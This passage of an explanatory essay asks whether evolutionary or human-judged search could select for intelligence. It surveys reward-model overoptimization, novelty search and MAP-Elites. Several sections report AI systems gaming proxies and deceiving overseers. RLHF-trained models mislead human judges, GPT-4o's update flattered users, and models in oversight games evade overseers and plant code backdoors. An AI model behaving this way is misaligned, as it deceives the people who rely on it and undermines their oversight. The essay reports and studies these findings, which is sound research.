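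This overstates the cost for an evolutionary search, where the experimenter doesn't have to be confident about every comparison. Noisy choices still improve the population on average, as they do in the model. The greater danger is that the experimenter will save money by giving each candidate less time. A judge can notice fluency in the first minute but may need an hour to see ability, so shorter tests would probably lower w.

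### Optimising against an imitation of human judgement

Developers of language models can't pay people to rate every answer a model gives during training. Instead, they have people compare a sample of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

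Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when answers are optimised for a reward model's score. To avoid the expense of human labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true ones. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores. As they optimised harder, the true score rose at first and then fell.

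One of their two methods was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, uses no gradients at all: the language model writes n answers, and the reward model picks its favourite. The true score R followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (Formally, d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The true score peaks at d = α/2β. Beyond d = α/β, the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

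Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers but not of extremely long ones. A person who breeds programs faces a similar risk, because later generations are unlike anything the person has learned to judge. Random error can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is true quality plus well-behaved noise, harder selection still improves true quality, though by less than the score suggests.

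Larger reward models were harder to exploit, which suggests that a better judge postpones the decline. Gao and colleagues also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable candidates automatically do more damage, but the comparison covered only two model sizes, and neither model was capable of deliberate manipulation.

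*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the 2022 experiment as the closest precedent for its work.

### When the judges are people

These experiments used a network in place of people, so they can't show whether real people would be fooled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 35 people who judged answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students who judged computer programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten for each program. The researchers knew the correct verdicts and paid the judges more for getting them right. The judges saw work from language models before and after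 RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward specific to the task and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
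| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the answers. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of the judges in each group made more errors on the later answers. They had not become careless, since the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on earlier ones.

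Wen and colleagues also used the same method to train models on the true verdicts. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the criterion rather than the training method.

The language models had only 7 billion parameters, and people with unlimited time had supplied the correct answers to the reading questions. So the candidates had overtaken what a person can check in a few minutes, but not human ability. The study is good evidence that selection amplifies whatever sways a hurried judge, but it provides little evidence about judges who are less capable than the candidates. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the skill of the judges, so it is unclear how much experts would have helped.

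### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the update combined several changes, nobody can say how much the ratings alone contributed.

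The decision to release the update was also selection by people, with no gradients involved. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

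OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Ratings on that scale contain very little random noise, but if users tend to reward agreement, more ratings only make that preference clearer. This matches the model, where removing the noise mostly improved appearance.

The case also supports human judgement. The expert testers had noticed a difference before the launch, and within two days of completing the rollout OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that the model was misbehaving. It then restored the previous version. People who spent longer with the model, or saw it in more situations, detected what quick ratings had missed.

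### What carries over to evolution

Nearly all of this evidence comes from gradient training, where a reward model can score a network's outputs millions of times. A person who breeds candidates by hand makes a few hundred choices before tiring. That is so little selection that the search may end while the true score is still rising.

The best-of-n experiments apply most directly to evolution, because they involve only variation and selection. Best-of-n selects once, whereas evolution selects again in each generation. Keeping the top fifth for seven generations is roughly as strict as picking one candidate in 78,000, which is already stricter than the largest of Gao and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is loose, because mutation keeps adding new variants and the judge may change their mind between generations.

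Training a new reward model on fresh human comparisons can help. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this k times along the way raises the final score by an amount proportional to log k. A person who looks at every generation supplies fresh judgement each time. But their calculation leaves out human error and covers only the reward model's errors. If people prefer confident answers, asking them again doesn't remove that preference.

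Evolution also needs suitable variation, so a search can select for flattery only if some candidates can produce it. The pictures on Picbreeder could not. In a population of programs that talk to their judge, flattery could evolve without any program intending to deceive, as long as some happened to agree with the judge more often and passed on that tendency.

### Is checking easier than producing?

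One weakness of the second premise is that people can often recognise a good result they couldn't have produced. For example, a sudoku solution takes a minute to check but much longer to find. If most intelligent work were like this, people could select candidates far above their own level.

Research is a harder test because there is no answer key. Kirgis and colleagues gave the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both reviewers were confident in rejecting them. They objected that the experiments were poorly motivated and that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. A further run with OpenAI's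 GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

So in the summer of 2026 expert judgement could still separate good research from work that only looked complete. The agents had done all the engineering, run hundreds of experiments and written full papers, which might have impressed a less informed reader. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues had chosen the reviewers because they had spent months on the same question. Their success shows that people can judge candidates that are still less capable than they are, which is consistent with human judgement becoming a worse signal in later generations.

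Each review also took an expert days, so the study covered only two papers. If a review took two days, a population of 100 would need 200 days of expert time per generation, and 50 generations would take one expert about 40 working years.

Checking a result is easier than producing it when the result contains the evidence needed to judge it, as a completed sudoku does. The quality of a research plan, a piece of advice or a political strategy depends on what would happen if someone followed it, so judging one well takes much of the knowledge needed to produce it. General intelligence involves a great deal of work of this kind.

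### Contests and proofs

A contest can rank candidates without a skilled judge. Somebody who knows only the rules of chess can count the wins of two grandmasters and discover which is stronger. The Elo system, which chess federations use for ratings, turns such results into numbers. A player rated g points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

which is 24% for a gap of 200 points and 9% for a gap of 400. The formula works just as well for players far above human level.

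But a contest can stop distinguishing stronger players from weaker ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs for a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The stronger models found this strategy, after which extra intelligence brought no advantage. A more complex game takes longer to reach this limit but still measures only skill at that game, which can be narrow, as chess computers show.

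The rules also have to determine the winner. Chatbot Arena produces Elo ratings too, but its users decide who wins by voting, so the ratings precisely measure how well each model pleases those users.

Formal proofs are the clearest exception to this argument, because checking them doesn't require human judgement. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, whether a student or a superhuman system wrote it. It can reject every invalid proof even if it is far less intelligent than the candidates.

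Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended, and to decide which theorems are worth proving. The faulty sorting program, which passed its tests by returning an empty list, shows why the statement needs checking. A proof checker also rejects an almost complete proof and a hopeless one alike, so it gives no signal for selection when no program in the population can complete a proof yet.

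Most tasks allow only partial checks, such as a set of tests for a program. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), training can tolerate some errors in a checker, but accepting wrong answers generally does more harm than rejecting right ones. The same should hold in evolution, because a wrongly accepted candidate becomes a parent, while rejecting a good candidate loses only one of many.

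### AI help for human judges

If people can't judge the candidates unaided, other AI systems might help them. Researchers call this scalable oversight. For example, AI systems can point out each other's mistakes or argue opposite sides in front of a judge. In another version, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then helps to check one stronger still. Every check must succeed for this to work, so three checks that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only about 51% of the time.

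Engels and colleagues estimated how well such chains would work in four games between language models. In each game, one side tried to get past the other's supervision. They gave the models ratings for general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, and calculated the chance of successful oversight for a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps in each case:

| Game | Task of the overseer | Estimated success |
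|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The other rates are close to the 9% a chess player could expect against an opponent rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues also found that success rates fall further when the overseen system is even stronger.

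These estimates may be too pessimistic for a breeding programme. The models in the games had instructions to defeat their overseers, whereas an evolving program need not have that goal. The games were also simplified, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But each estimate covers a single attempt at oversight, while an evolutionary search would depend on the judge in every generation.

An AI assistant is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the person it helps, but some evidence suggests that it often doesn't. In *Whose Gold?*, three AI judges agreed with the crowd-workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes systems that learned to make wrong answers more convincing to an AI judge, and these answers could also fool judges from other model families. If so, a panel of different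 AI judges would not fully protect against the problem.

AI judges are also unreliable on the long work that people most need help with. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested how well they could find faults in the work of AI research agents. The best overall scores were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for the final report. The judges were better at noticing badly formed tool calls than claims that the evidence didn't support.

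In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they listed the fatal ones alongside lots of minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking their methods. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, which was the right verdict. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether that reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

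## What happens when search rewards novelty instead of progress?

Selecting for progress requires recognising it, which becomes harder as the candidates improve. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, removes this requirement by rewarding candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, however badly they perform. Lehman and Stanley reasoned that nobody can tell in advance which variants are stepping stones, but a variant that does something new at least gives the search a new place to start from. Novelty can therefore serve as a proxy for a variant's potential to lead to better ones.

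### How novelty search works

Novelty search fits inside almost any evolutionary algorithm, because it changes only the score. In Lehman and Stanley's first experiments, NEAT evolved networks for maze robots like those that Woolley and Stanley later used, and each robot had 400 time steps. The search then worked as follows:

1. Run each robot and record its behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that sums up what it did. Here the descriptor was just the two coordinates of the place where the robot stopped.
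2. Measure the distance from this descriptor to those of the other robots in the population and in the archive, a permanent store of earlier behaviours.
3. Average the distances to the k nearest of them. This average is the robot's novelty.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. Breed from the most novel robots and repeat.
6. Check separately whether any robot has reached the exit, since the score gives no sign of it.

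As a formula, the novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

where μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. Their threshold for the archive began at 3 and adjusted itself. It fell by 5% if 2,500 robots in a row failed to qualify, and rose by 20% if more than four qualified in that time. Every robot also had a 0.1% chance of entering the archive regardless of its novelty.

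For a small invented example, let k be 3 and the maze 200 units square, with its exit at (30, 170). Earlier robots stopped at (30, 149), (30, 152), (33, 154), (120, 80), (150, 100) and (80, 40). Two new robots, P and Q, now finish their runs:

| Robot | Stopped at | Distances to three nearest neighbours | Novelty | Distance to exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (30, 150) | 1, 2, 5 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Q | (150, 40) | 50, 60, 70 | 60 | 177 |

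P has run into a dead end beside the exit, where several earlier robots also stopped. A search that rewards closeness to the exit would breed from P, while novelty search would breed from Q. Only Q is novel enough to enter the archive. The reward for stopping where Q did falls as more robots stop there. A second robot would have neighbours at distances 0, 50 and 60, and so a novelty of 37, and a fourth would score zero.

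The archive records where the search has been, so that the population isn't rewarded for returning to an area it has left. Salehi and colleagues (2021) note that earlier searches without an archive seem to have explored less reliably and less evenly. The archive need not be large, at least in a maze. When Lehman and Stanley kept only the 250 most recent entries, the search still succeeded in all 40 runs.

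### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with selection by closeness to the exit in two mazes. In the medium maze, dead ends lead close to the exit. In the hard maze, a robot has to move well away from the exit before approaching it. They ran each method 40 times, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run, each a test of one robot. As a control, they gave robots random scores, so that chance picked the parents.

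| Criterion | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Hard maze: average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | – |
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Random | 21 | – | 4 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than choosing parents at random. NEAT and its settings were the same in every case, so the differences in results came from the selection criterion.

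In 2011 they added a harder task, in which a two-legged robot had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. It could sense only whether each foot touched the ground. The descriptor was the position of the robot's centre of mass after each second, a total of 30 numbers. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when selection rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from selection for distance walked 6.8 metres. About 80% of the novelty runs found a regular, repeating step, while more than 40% of the distance runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps.

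This comparison is less controlled than the one in the mazes, where both scores used only the final position, because the novelty score for walking also used the robot's path. Lehman and Stanley reply that a fitness function couldn't have included the path without favouring a particular style of walking. That is true, but it remains unclear how much of the gain came from the extra information.

Other researchers have since repeated the maze experiments. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017), novelty search solved the hard maze in 93 of 100 runs. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Herel, Zogatova and colleagues, 2022) replaced NEAT with a network of fixed size and changed only its weights. Novelty search then succeeded in 23 of 50 runs, and selection by closeness succeeded in none. Novelty search still did better than selection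 by closeness, but its success rate evidently depends a lot on the rest of the algorithm.

The mazes were also built to deceive a search that rewards closeness to the exit, so the results can't show how novelty search would do on an ordinary problem. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is the better method. One weakness they mention is that it has no pressure to improve a solution once it has found one. They cite an experiment by Mouret in which rewarding novelty alone solved the maze fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness produced robots that stopped nearer the exit.

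### Why simple behaviours run out first

A search that rewards novelty has no goal, but it only has to cover the possible behaviours, which are far fewer than the possible networks. Very many different networks make a robot stop in the same corner, and once a few robots have stopped there, all those networks score almost nothing.

Novelty search at first rewards two-legged robots for falling over in different ways. The ways to fall are limited, so a robot eventually has to stay upright for a moment to do something new, and later it has to take a step. Lehman and Stanley apply the same reasoning to a checkers program that always loses to a world-class opponent. It can lose in a new way each time until it runs out of ways to lose.

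NEAT starts with small networks, which strengthens this ordering because the search first tries the behaviours that small networks can produce. Lehman and Stanley think this protects the search from erratic behaviour, which they expect to need a larger network. The successful networks in their experiments were also compact. The walking robots' networks averaged 88 connections under novelty search and 273 under selection by distance.

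Growing the networks can't be essential, though, because Mouret repeated the maze results with networks that began with random structures, and Herel and colleagues' networks never grew at all. For mazes, it seems to be enough that the easy places to stop fill up.

Some biologists explain complex organisms by the kind of upward drift seen in Polyworld's random runs. Lehman and Stanley don't claim that natural evolution rewards novelty as such, though they point out that it sometimes does. Female guppies, for example, prefer males that look unfamiliar.

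But a behaviour can be new and hard to produce without being interesting. After a robot solves the maze, its descendants can keep stopping at slightly different points for as long as the search runs. Lehman and Stanley concede that an observer would find this underwhelming.

### Does the descriptor smuggle in the goal?

In novelty search, the practitioner has to decide what counts as behaviour. Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position because the task was to reach a certain place. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that the search's exploration, diversity and final result therefore depend on the practitioner's beliefs.

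Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of descriptor matters in the hard maze. First they laid a grid over the maze and recorded only the square in which the robot stopped. Performance hardly changed until the grid was down to 16 squares, when the search took about three times as long but still succeeded. Then they used the robot's distance from the exit as the descriptor, which groups robots in rings around the exit, even if they are on opposite sides of the maze. The search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. It seems that a descriptor can be crude as long as it doesn't group behaviors that could lead to a solution with dead ends.

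In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) made this idea more exact by defining a candidate's potential as how likely its descendants are to reach each level of fitness. A good descriptor merges candidates with the same potential and separates those with different potential. They tested this on a 100 by 100 grid, where mutation moved a point that started at (0, 0) and had to reach (99, 99).

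The search took an average of 63,440 evaluations to reach the goal when the descriptor was the point's position. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so (20, 70) and (70, 20) have the same potential. When the researchers folded the grid along this diagonal, giving such pairs the same descriptor, the average fell to 27,427. When they folded it along the other diagonal instead, the number of different behaviours was the same, but the search reached the goal in only 6 of 70 runs, each limited to two million evaluations.

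The second fold puts (99, 99) on top of (0, 0), so the goal has the same descriptor as the starting point of the whole first generation. Once a point crossed the middle of the grid, every further step towards the goal moved its descriptor back towards those the search had already seen. A bad descriptor can therefore mislead novelty search as thoroughly as a bad fitness function can mislead a search for the objective. Lehman and Stanley describe novelty search as immune to deception because it ignores the objective, but this is true only of deception by a fitness function.

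Choosing a good behavior descriptor is hard even for specialists. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared describing a robot by its final position with describing it by its position at eight moments during the run. Final position alone worked better in the medium maze and equally well in the hard maze. In a third, star-shaped maze it did much worse, perhaps because robots that got stuck in the same narrow corridor had arrived there in different ways. The researchers had expected the opposite. They conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as difficult as solving the problem, and find it ironic that a method meant to ignore fitness needs knowledge so closely tied to it.

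They also give the best reply to the objection. Designing a descriptor requires knowing only which features of a candidate's behaviour affect success, while designing a fitness function also requires knowing how they affect it. In the hard maze, the designer had to know that position matters, but not that the path to the exit first leads away from it. This difference helps most in deceptive problems, where people are most likely to misjudge how a feature affects success.

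Some researchers have tried to reduce the designer's part further. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) proposes having the computer learn the descriptor instead. Herel and colleagues think that novelty search involves too much supervision, and that in nature the environment itself rewards an animal for being different. They scattered imaginary pieces of sugar around the maze and rewarded each robot for every piece it was the first to collect. This solved the hard maze in 35 of 50 runs, compared with 23 for novelty search. However, it worked best with sugar on every pixel, which comes close to counting the places that a robot was first to reach, and the designer had still chosen to reward robots for where they went.

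### Endless useless novelty

Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls of the hard maze, so that robots could wander off into unlimited empty space. A robot that drifted away in a slightly new direction then scored as high as one that had learned to get round an obstacle. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs, and selection by closeness to the goal solved it in 2, so novelty search had lost nearly all of its advantage.

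Irrelevant numbers in a descriptor have a similar effect. In another of Kistemaker and Whiteson's experiments, each candidate consisted of four points on the grid, and only the first point had to reach the goal. When the descriptor recorded three of the points, 21 of 70 runs failed, and when it recorded all four, 29 did. The search spent its time on new arrangements of points that made no difference to success. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014), which evolved teams of robots, cites several other findings of this kind and adds a reward for fitness to keep the search directed at the task.

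One result seems to contradict this. Lehman and Stanley recorded a maze robot's position 200 times during its run, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, and the search did about as well as before. They attribute this to NEAT trying small networks first. Kistemaker and Whiteson's simpler explanation is that the numbers were strongly related. The robot can't jump from one place to another, and in the hard maze its earlier positions largely determine where it ends up. The search is therefore slowed by the number of ways in which behaviour can vary independently, which may be small even when the descriptor is long.

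*Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, a 2019 paper by Stéphane Doncieux and colleagues, argues that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random search in the space of behaviours, sampling every kind of behaviour about equally often. This is useful because the computer can't pick behaviours directly. It can only change genotypes, and random genotypes mostly produce the same few behaviours.

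Covering a maze uniformly is enough to solve it. In the hard maze, a robot succeeded if it stopped within five units of the exit. That circle covers about 79 of the maze's 40,000 square units, so about one robot in 500 would succeed if they stopped at random places. Novelty search needed 35,109 evaluations, far more than 500, presumably because most of them went into learning to reach the far parts of the maze at all.

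Successful behaviour quickly becomes rarer as it depends on more independent features. If each feature must fall within the right tenth of its range, one behaviour in 100 is good enough when there are two features, and one in ten billion when there are ten. If intelligence depends on many features that can vary separately, a search that sampled all possible behaviours evenly would almost never find it.

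### Does novelty search favour evolvability?

Defenders of novelty search can answer that it produces more than coverage. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) call a candidate evolvable if its mutated offspring cover a large part of the reachable behaviours and are spread evenly over it. In their experiments, novelty search produced evolvable candidates, and kept doing so long after the population had reached the limits of what was possible.

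Doncieux and colleagues attribute this to the changing reward. A robot that stops in an empty part of the maze scores well, but if its offspring all stop there too, the area fills up and the whole family's score falls. A family whose offspring stop in many different places keeps finding less crowded areas. Selection therefore favours genotypes in which a small mutation changes behaviour a lot, even though that property is not rewarded directly.

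This kind of evolvability would be useful to an experimenter whose goals may change. But the definition measures only how widely the offspring are spread, so a robot whose offspring scatter haphazardly over the maze is as evolvable as one whose offspring navigate it in different ways. The skull network on Picbreeder had a different advantage: its mutations changed one meaningful feature at a time. A descriptor made of final positions doesn't show whether a maze robot's mutations do anything comparable.

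### Surprise search

Novelty search rewards a candidate for differing from behaviours that have already occurred. Surprise search, a method from Gravina and colleagues, instead rewards it for differing from the behaviours that recent trends would lead one to expect. They illustrate the difference with a game in which someone turns over cards one at a time. If every card so far has been different, another new card is novel but expected, and a repeat would be surprising.

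In the maze, the algorithm sorts the robots' final positions into clusters and compares each cluster's centre across the last two generations. It then extends the movement in a straight line to predict the next centre. If a centre moved from (40, 60) to (50, 70), the prediction is (60, 80). A robot's score is its distance from the nearest prediction, or its average distance from the nearest two. The algorithm keeps no permanent archive, so the search can return to an area it has left if the trend was pointing elsewhere.

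Gravina and colleagues ran each method 100 times on the hard maze and on a harder one with more dead ends, which selection by closeness never solved. They also tried a version that used the current clusters and made no predictions:

| Maze | Novelty search | Surprise search | Surprise search without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 93 | 99 | 61 |
| Very hard | 85 | 99 | 88 |

Prediction clearly helped. It is less certain that surprise is a better criterion than novelty, because the researchers tuned both methods on the same mazes and tried about 24 combinations of settings for surprise search and six for novelty search. They report that surprise search was also faster on average, and succeeded more often, in 60 computer-generated mazes. Surprise search still needs a descriptor, which in these experiments was again the final position.

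### What descriptor would make novelty require thought?

In a maze, the behaviours that remain once the easy ones have run out happen to require navigation. To evolve intelligence in the same way, an experimenter would need a descriptor for which the remaining behaviours require thought. Final position is not enough, because on the nutrient trail in Avida, organisms that learned the cues and organisms that merely recovered from each mistake could both reach the end and would be treated as the same. Recording every action makes too many distinctions, because an organism can produce endless new sequences by moving erratically.

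Some evidence suggests that novelty can help learning to evolve. Lehman and Stanley cite two independent studies from 2009, one by Risi, Vanderbleek, Hughes and Stanley and the other by Soltoggio and Jones, in which rewarding novel behaviour helped produce networks that learn during their lifetimes. According to Kistemaker and Whiteson, the tasks were deceptive for ordinary selection. They also mention work by Gomez on tasks in which an agent can't observe everything it needs to know, which often makes memory useful. In those tasks, keeping a population diverse in behaviour worked significantly better than keeping it diverse in genotype.

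An invented example shows how novelty could succeed at this. A robot makes ten trips down a corridor that ends in a left or right turn, and food is always on the left. The experimenter then resets the robot's memory and gives it ten more trips, with the food always on the right. The descriptor is the turn the robot makes on the last trip of each set.

| Rule the robot follows | Final turns | Food found in 20 trips |
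|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | left, left | 10 |
| Always turn right | right, right | 10 |
| Start left; repeat a turn that found food, otherwise switch | left, right | 19 |
| Start left; switch after finding food, otherwise repeat the turn | right, left | 1 |

A robot that ignores the food makes the same final turn both times, so it can produce only the first two descriptors. Once these are common, a robot has to remember what it found to do anything new. The last robot in the table remembers what it found but responds to it in the wrong way. Selection by food would eliminate it immediately, even though it would become the best of the four just by reversing its response. Novelty search rewards it as much as it rewards the robot that learned correctly.

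But the example works because its designer knew that the food would move and that a robot's last turn would show whether it had noticed. A more neutral descriptor that recorded all 20 turns would allow about 524,000 behaviours, nearly all of them complicated and pointless reactions to food. And with the short descriptor, the search ends once it has found four behaviours. It would never select for robots that could learn a second task or plan a route unless somebody changed the corridor.

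## Can search keep standards without a single goal?

Novelty search ignores how well a candidate performs, while selection by performance alone discards weak candidates that could lead to better ones. Quality diversity methods try to avoid both problems by comparing each candidate only with others that behave similarly. Some other methods let every candidate that meets a minimum requirement reproduce, and others change the tasks along with the candidates.

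### The best of each kind

In 2011 Lehman and Stanley proposed a version of novelty search in which candidates also compete on performance, but only with their nearest neighbours. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain the reason with an analogy. Ranking a varied population by speed makes bacteria and butterflies race against bears and badgers, which doesn't help anyone who wants the fastest butterfly. Mouret and Clune's own algorithm, MAP-Elites, is simpler:

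1. Choose a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features, such as height and weight. The features make up the behaviour descriptor.
2. Divide the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
3. Generate some random candidates, measure them, and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two belong in the same cell, keep the better one.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its occupant.
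5. Measure the copy. If its cell is empty, or it performs better than the occupant, it takes the cell. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat from step 4.

Take the six walking robots again, with distance as the measure of performance and with energy use and number of steps as the features. A and D both take at least 45 steps and use under 25 joules, so they compete for one cell, and A wins because it walks 10 metres and D only 6. B beats F in the same way, and C beats E. Three of the six cells now have an occupant. Suppose the next four offspring are these:

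- A copy of A with a stride of 30 centimetres walks 15 metres on 45 joules. Its cell is empty, so it stays.
- A copy of B with 30 steps walks 9 metres on 27 joules. B already holds that cell with 12 metres, so the copy goes.
- A copy of C with 40 steps walks 20 metres on 100 joules and fills an empty cell.
- A copy of the first offspring with 70 steps walks 21 metres on 63 joules and replaces its parent.

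| | Under 25 J | 25 to 75 J | Over 75 J |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer than 45 steps** | empty | B, 12 m | empty → 20 m |
| **45 steps or more** | A, 10 m | empty → 15 m → 21 m | C, 30 m |

Selection by distance kept C and E, two robots of the same kind. MAP-Elites drops E, although only C walked further, and keeps A, whose grandchild is now the second-best walker in the grid. Selection by metres per joule picked a robot that hardly moved. MAP-Elites also avoids this problem, because a robot can hold a low-energy cell only by walking further than its rivals in that cell.

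Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to report whether a pattern was present on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The grid had 512 by 512 cells and arranged networks by their connection cost and how far they divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling or Lehman and Stanley's method. Its best network also beat the best from the ordinary algorithm, even though that algorithm searched only for performance. Mouret and Clune think this is because the problem is deceptive. When they traced the ancestry of four networks, the lineages often crossed distant parts of the grid. They describe the paper as a preliminary draft and warn that the data could change.

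The designer still chooses a performance measure, but now has to choose the features as well. Mouret and Clune give an example in which choosing a feature is easier than adjusting the performance measure. Clune and others had earlier evolved soft robots from four materials, and the robots rarely contained a stiff one that resembled bone. A bonus for using it might have led to robots with far too much. If the amount of bone is a feature, the search looks for the fastest robot at every amount, so the designer doesn't have to know beforehand which amount is best.

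### Thirteen thousand ways to walk

Most robots in such a grid perform worse than the champion, but they become useful when circumstances change. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) tested this on a real six-legged robot that had to keep walking after an injury. Its gait depended on 36 numbers, but the descriptor used only six, which gave the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five levels for each leg, the grid had 15,625 cells. A search using a simulation of the undamaged robot filled about 13,000 of them with the fastest gaits it found.

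The researchers then damaged the real robot without giving it any information about what was wrong. It tried the gait with the best predicted speed and measured how fast it actually walked. A statistical model then revised the prediction for that gait and for similar ones. If a gait that relied on the broken leg failed, the predictions for other gaits that relied on it fell too. The robot continued until it found a gait that reached at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait on the map. For comparison, the researchers used a standard hand-designed gait:

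| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found from the map (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The speeds for gaits from the map are medians of 40 experiments. In the four damaged conditions, the robot typically needed eight trials and just over a minute to find a gait that worked. When the researchers applied the same kind of trial and error directly to the 36 numbers, without a map, they found no working gait.

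A search for only the fastest gait would have kept one way of walking, probably one that used every leg. The map also held gaits that barely used the left middle leg, and some of these still worked well after the researchers removed that leg. The choice of descriptor did not matter much, as the results were similar when Cully and colleagues picked six features at random from a list of 63.

This is good evidence that variety is worth keeping, but walking is an easy case for quality diversity because speed adequately measures performance in every cell and six features are enough. A grid with 20 features at five levels each would have about 95 trillion cells. An experimenter who wants intelligence would probably need many features, and would still have to decide how to measure performance within each cell.

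### A pass mark instead of a ranking

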